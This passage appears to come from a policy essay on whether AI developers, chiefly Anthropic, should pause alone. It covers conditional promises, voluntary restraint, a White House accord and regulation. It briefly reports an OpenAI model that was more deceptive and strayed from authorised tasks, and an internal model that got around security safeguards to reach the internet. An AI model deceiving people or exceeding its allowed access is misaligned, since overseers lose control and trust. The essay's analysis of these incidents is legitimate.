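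Whether a pause reduces risk can depend on how likely other developers are to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer carries on, 11 per cent if it pauses alone, and 4 per cent if the others pause too. If the others follow with probability *r*, the risk if it pauses is 4*r* + 11(1 − *r*), or 11 − 7*r*, per cent. This is below 10 per cent if *r* is more than one in seven. If the developer resumes as soon as it sees that nobody is following, a failed pause might raise the risk to only 10.2 per cent. Pausing would then be safer than carrying on if *r* were more than about 3 per cent.

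A developer can therefore accept everything Anthropic says about pausing alone and still have a reason to try it. Anthropic might reply that its rivals would never follow, or that even a short pause would do lasting damage to its position. Both replies depend on facts about particular companies at a particular time, and the policy contains no estimate of the rivals' response or the damage.

Irving also doubts that companies will act on conditional promises, because they would have to interpret ambiguous evidence about what others will do. His doubt applies directly to Anthropic's promises to delay. A company can tell whether it has stopped training more easily than it can tell whether all its competitors can contain catastrophic risk.

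### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some people had reason to rely on Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's thousands of recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who turned down another job because of the pledge has a stronger complaint than an ordinary customer.

In Anthropic's favour, it always intended the policy to change, had warned readers about competitors in a footnote, and announced the change openly before it had to choose between the pledge and its competitive position. Those who relied on the pledge at least had a chance to object or leave.

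The reason for the change is harder to defend. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and everyone knew they might be less careful. Under Hobbes's rule, a fear that did not stop someone from making a promise cannot excuse them from keeping it. Anthropic would need to show that something new had happened, such as competitors catching up faster than it expected or governments failing to regulate. Even then, it could have kept the promise to stop as the default and widened the exception.

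A promise that a developer can withdraw may still have some value, because legislators can more easily require a safeguard that leading companies already use. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But withdrawing a promise can also do harm beyond the developer's own models, because opponents of regulation can point out that even a safety-minded company found the rule impractical.

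The physicist Max Tegmark makes a related criticism, accusing AI companies of having stalled regulation for years. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him as telling Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies "had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law". Not all companies acted alike, and one that supported regulation cannot be blamed when others defeat it. But he is right that leading companies help create the conditions they later cite as reasons not to act alone.

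### Restraint without a treaty

Developers have held back models without a treaty or a guarantee that rivals would do the same. Reuters reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

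This shows that a developer can withhold a release during a race. It is weaker evidence that a developer will make large sacrifices, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had a replacement ready within weeks. A company that withholds a product can also keep using the model internally and train the next one.

OpenAI went further that month and halted training of its strongest models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

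Anthropic followed in November without any such incident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and its own security. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, the delay is a counterexample to a strong reading of Anthropic's own argument, because the company evidently thought it could pause alone for six weeks without making the world less safe.

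Amodei also wants the law to make every developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try this alone, but for only 14 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate what each measure would achieve:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
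|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain. The figures for waiting also assume that the waiting continues throughout the period of rapid progress. A rival that did not wait could still reach the same point first.

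Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait unconditionally, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. This principle is convincing if Anthropic's own model is the danger and stopping it would leave more time. It is less convincing if a rival would reach the same point on the same day, but Amodei has not shown that this would happen after 60 days and not after 14. He could reasonably choose a shorter period for an experiment, but he would then owe people an explanation of what result would lead Anthropic to lengthen it.

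### The White House accord

On 29 September, a day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to one Anthropic had already promised to take alone, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

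The accord could make promises that depend on competitors' conduct more useful. If auditors inspected every leading American company and published comparable findings, Anthropic would have much better evidence of whether its rivals were careful. Companies would then find it harder to avoid such a promise by claiming not to know whether its condition held.

This depends on what the auditors examine and disclose. A company could have good internal controls and still train a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Chinese developers are not among the six, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them. Participation is also voluntary, so the accord is more like a shared promise than a regime with penalties, although the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that deceived its customers about keeping it.

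### What competition does not excuse

The argument that a lone pause would backfire can excuse a developer from some kinds of restraint, but not from telling the truth about the danger. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which commits it to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Mowshowitz complains that the company fell short of this when it sold shares, mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly in its filing and playing down the danger. If he is right, competition does not excuse the company, because a franker account would not have helped a rival build anything.

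Some technical details could speed up other developers, so a developer can show those to evaluators or a government in confidence instead of publishing them. It should not use these details as a reason to withhold its conclusions or to stop evaluators from saying how much they were unable to publish.

Competition also gives developers a reason to support regulation, because a law can bind their rivals too. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* treats Anthropic's case against pausing alone as a serious argument, but one that shows the limits of voluntary commitments. If a developer refuses to stop alone because others would continue, it loses that excuse when it lobbies against a rule that would stop everyone.

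Amodei's November essay calls for compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from being sued. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These are only statements so far. A better test of the companies' commitment will be whether they support particular bills that would burden them, and keep supporting those bills when rivals object.

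A developer loses almost nothing by being the first to adopt a safeguard that costs little and works whether or not others adopt it, so refusing such a safeguard is also hard to justify. Anthropic has promised to make an effort to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost, but it has the same reason to adopt one that no rival has yet tried, and it sometimes does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The company had aimed for the system to do at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward programme combined.

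Finally, the argument works only for a developer that believes its own participation makes people safer. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He rightly attaches no condition about competitors. But he says this in an essay, and the policy contains no equivalent promise. Anthropic could add one without giving any rival an advantage. With the promise, it could describe the evidence that would change its mind and name someone outside the company who could say when that evidence had arrived.
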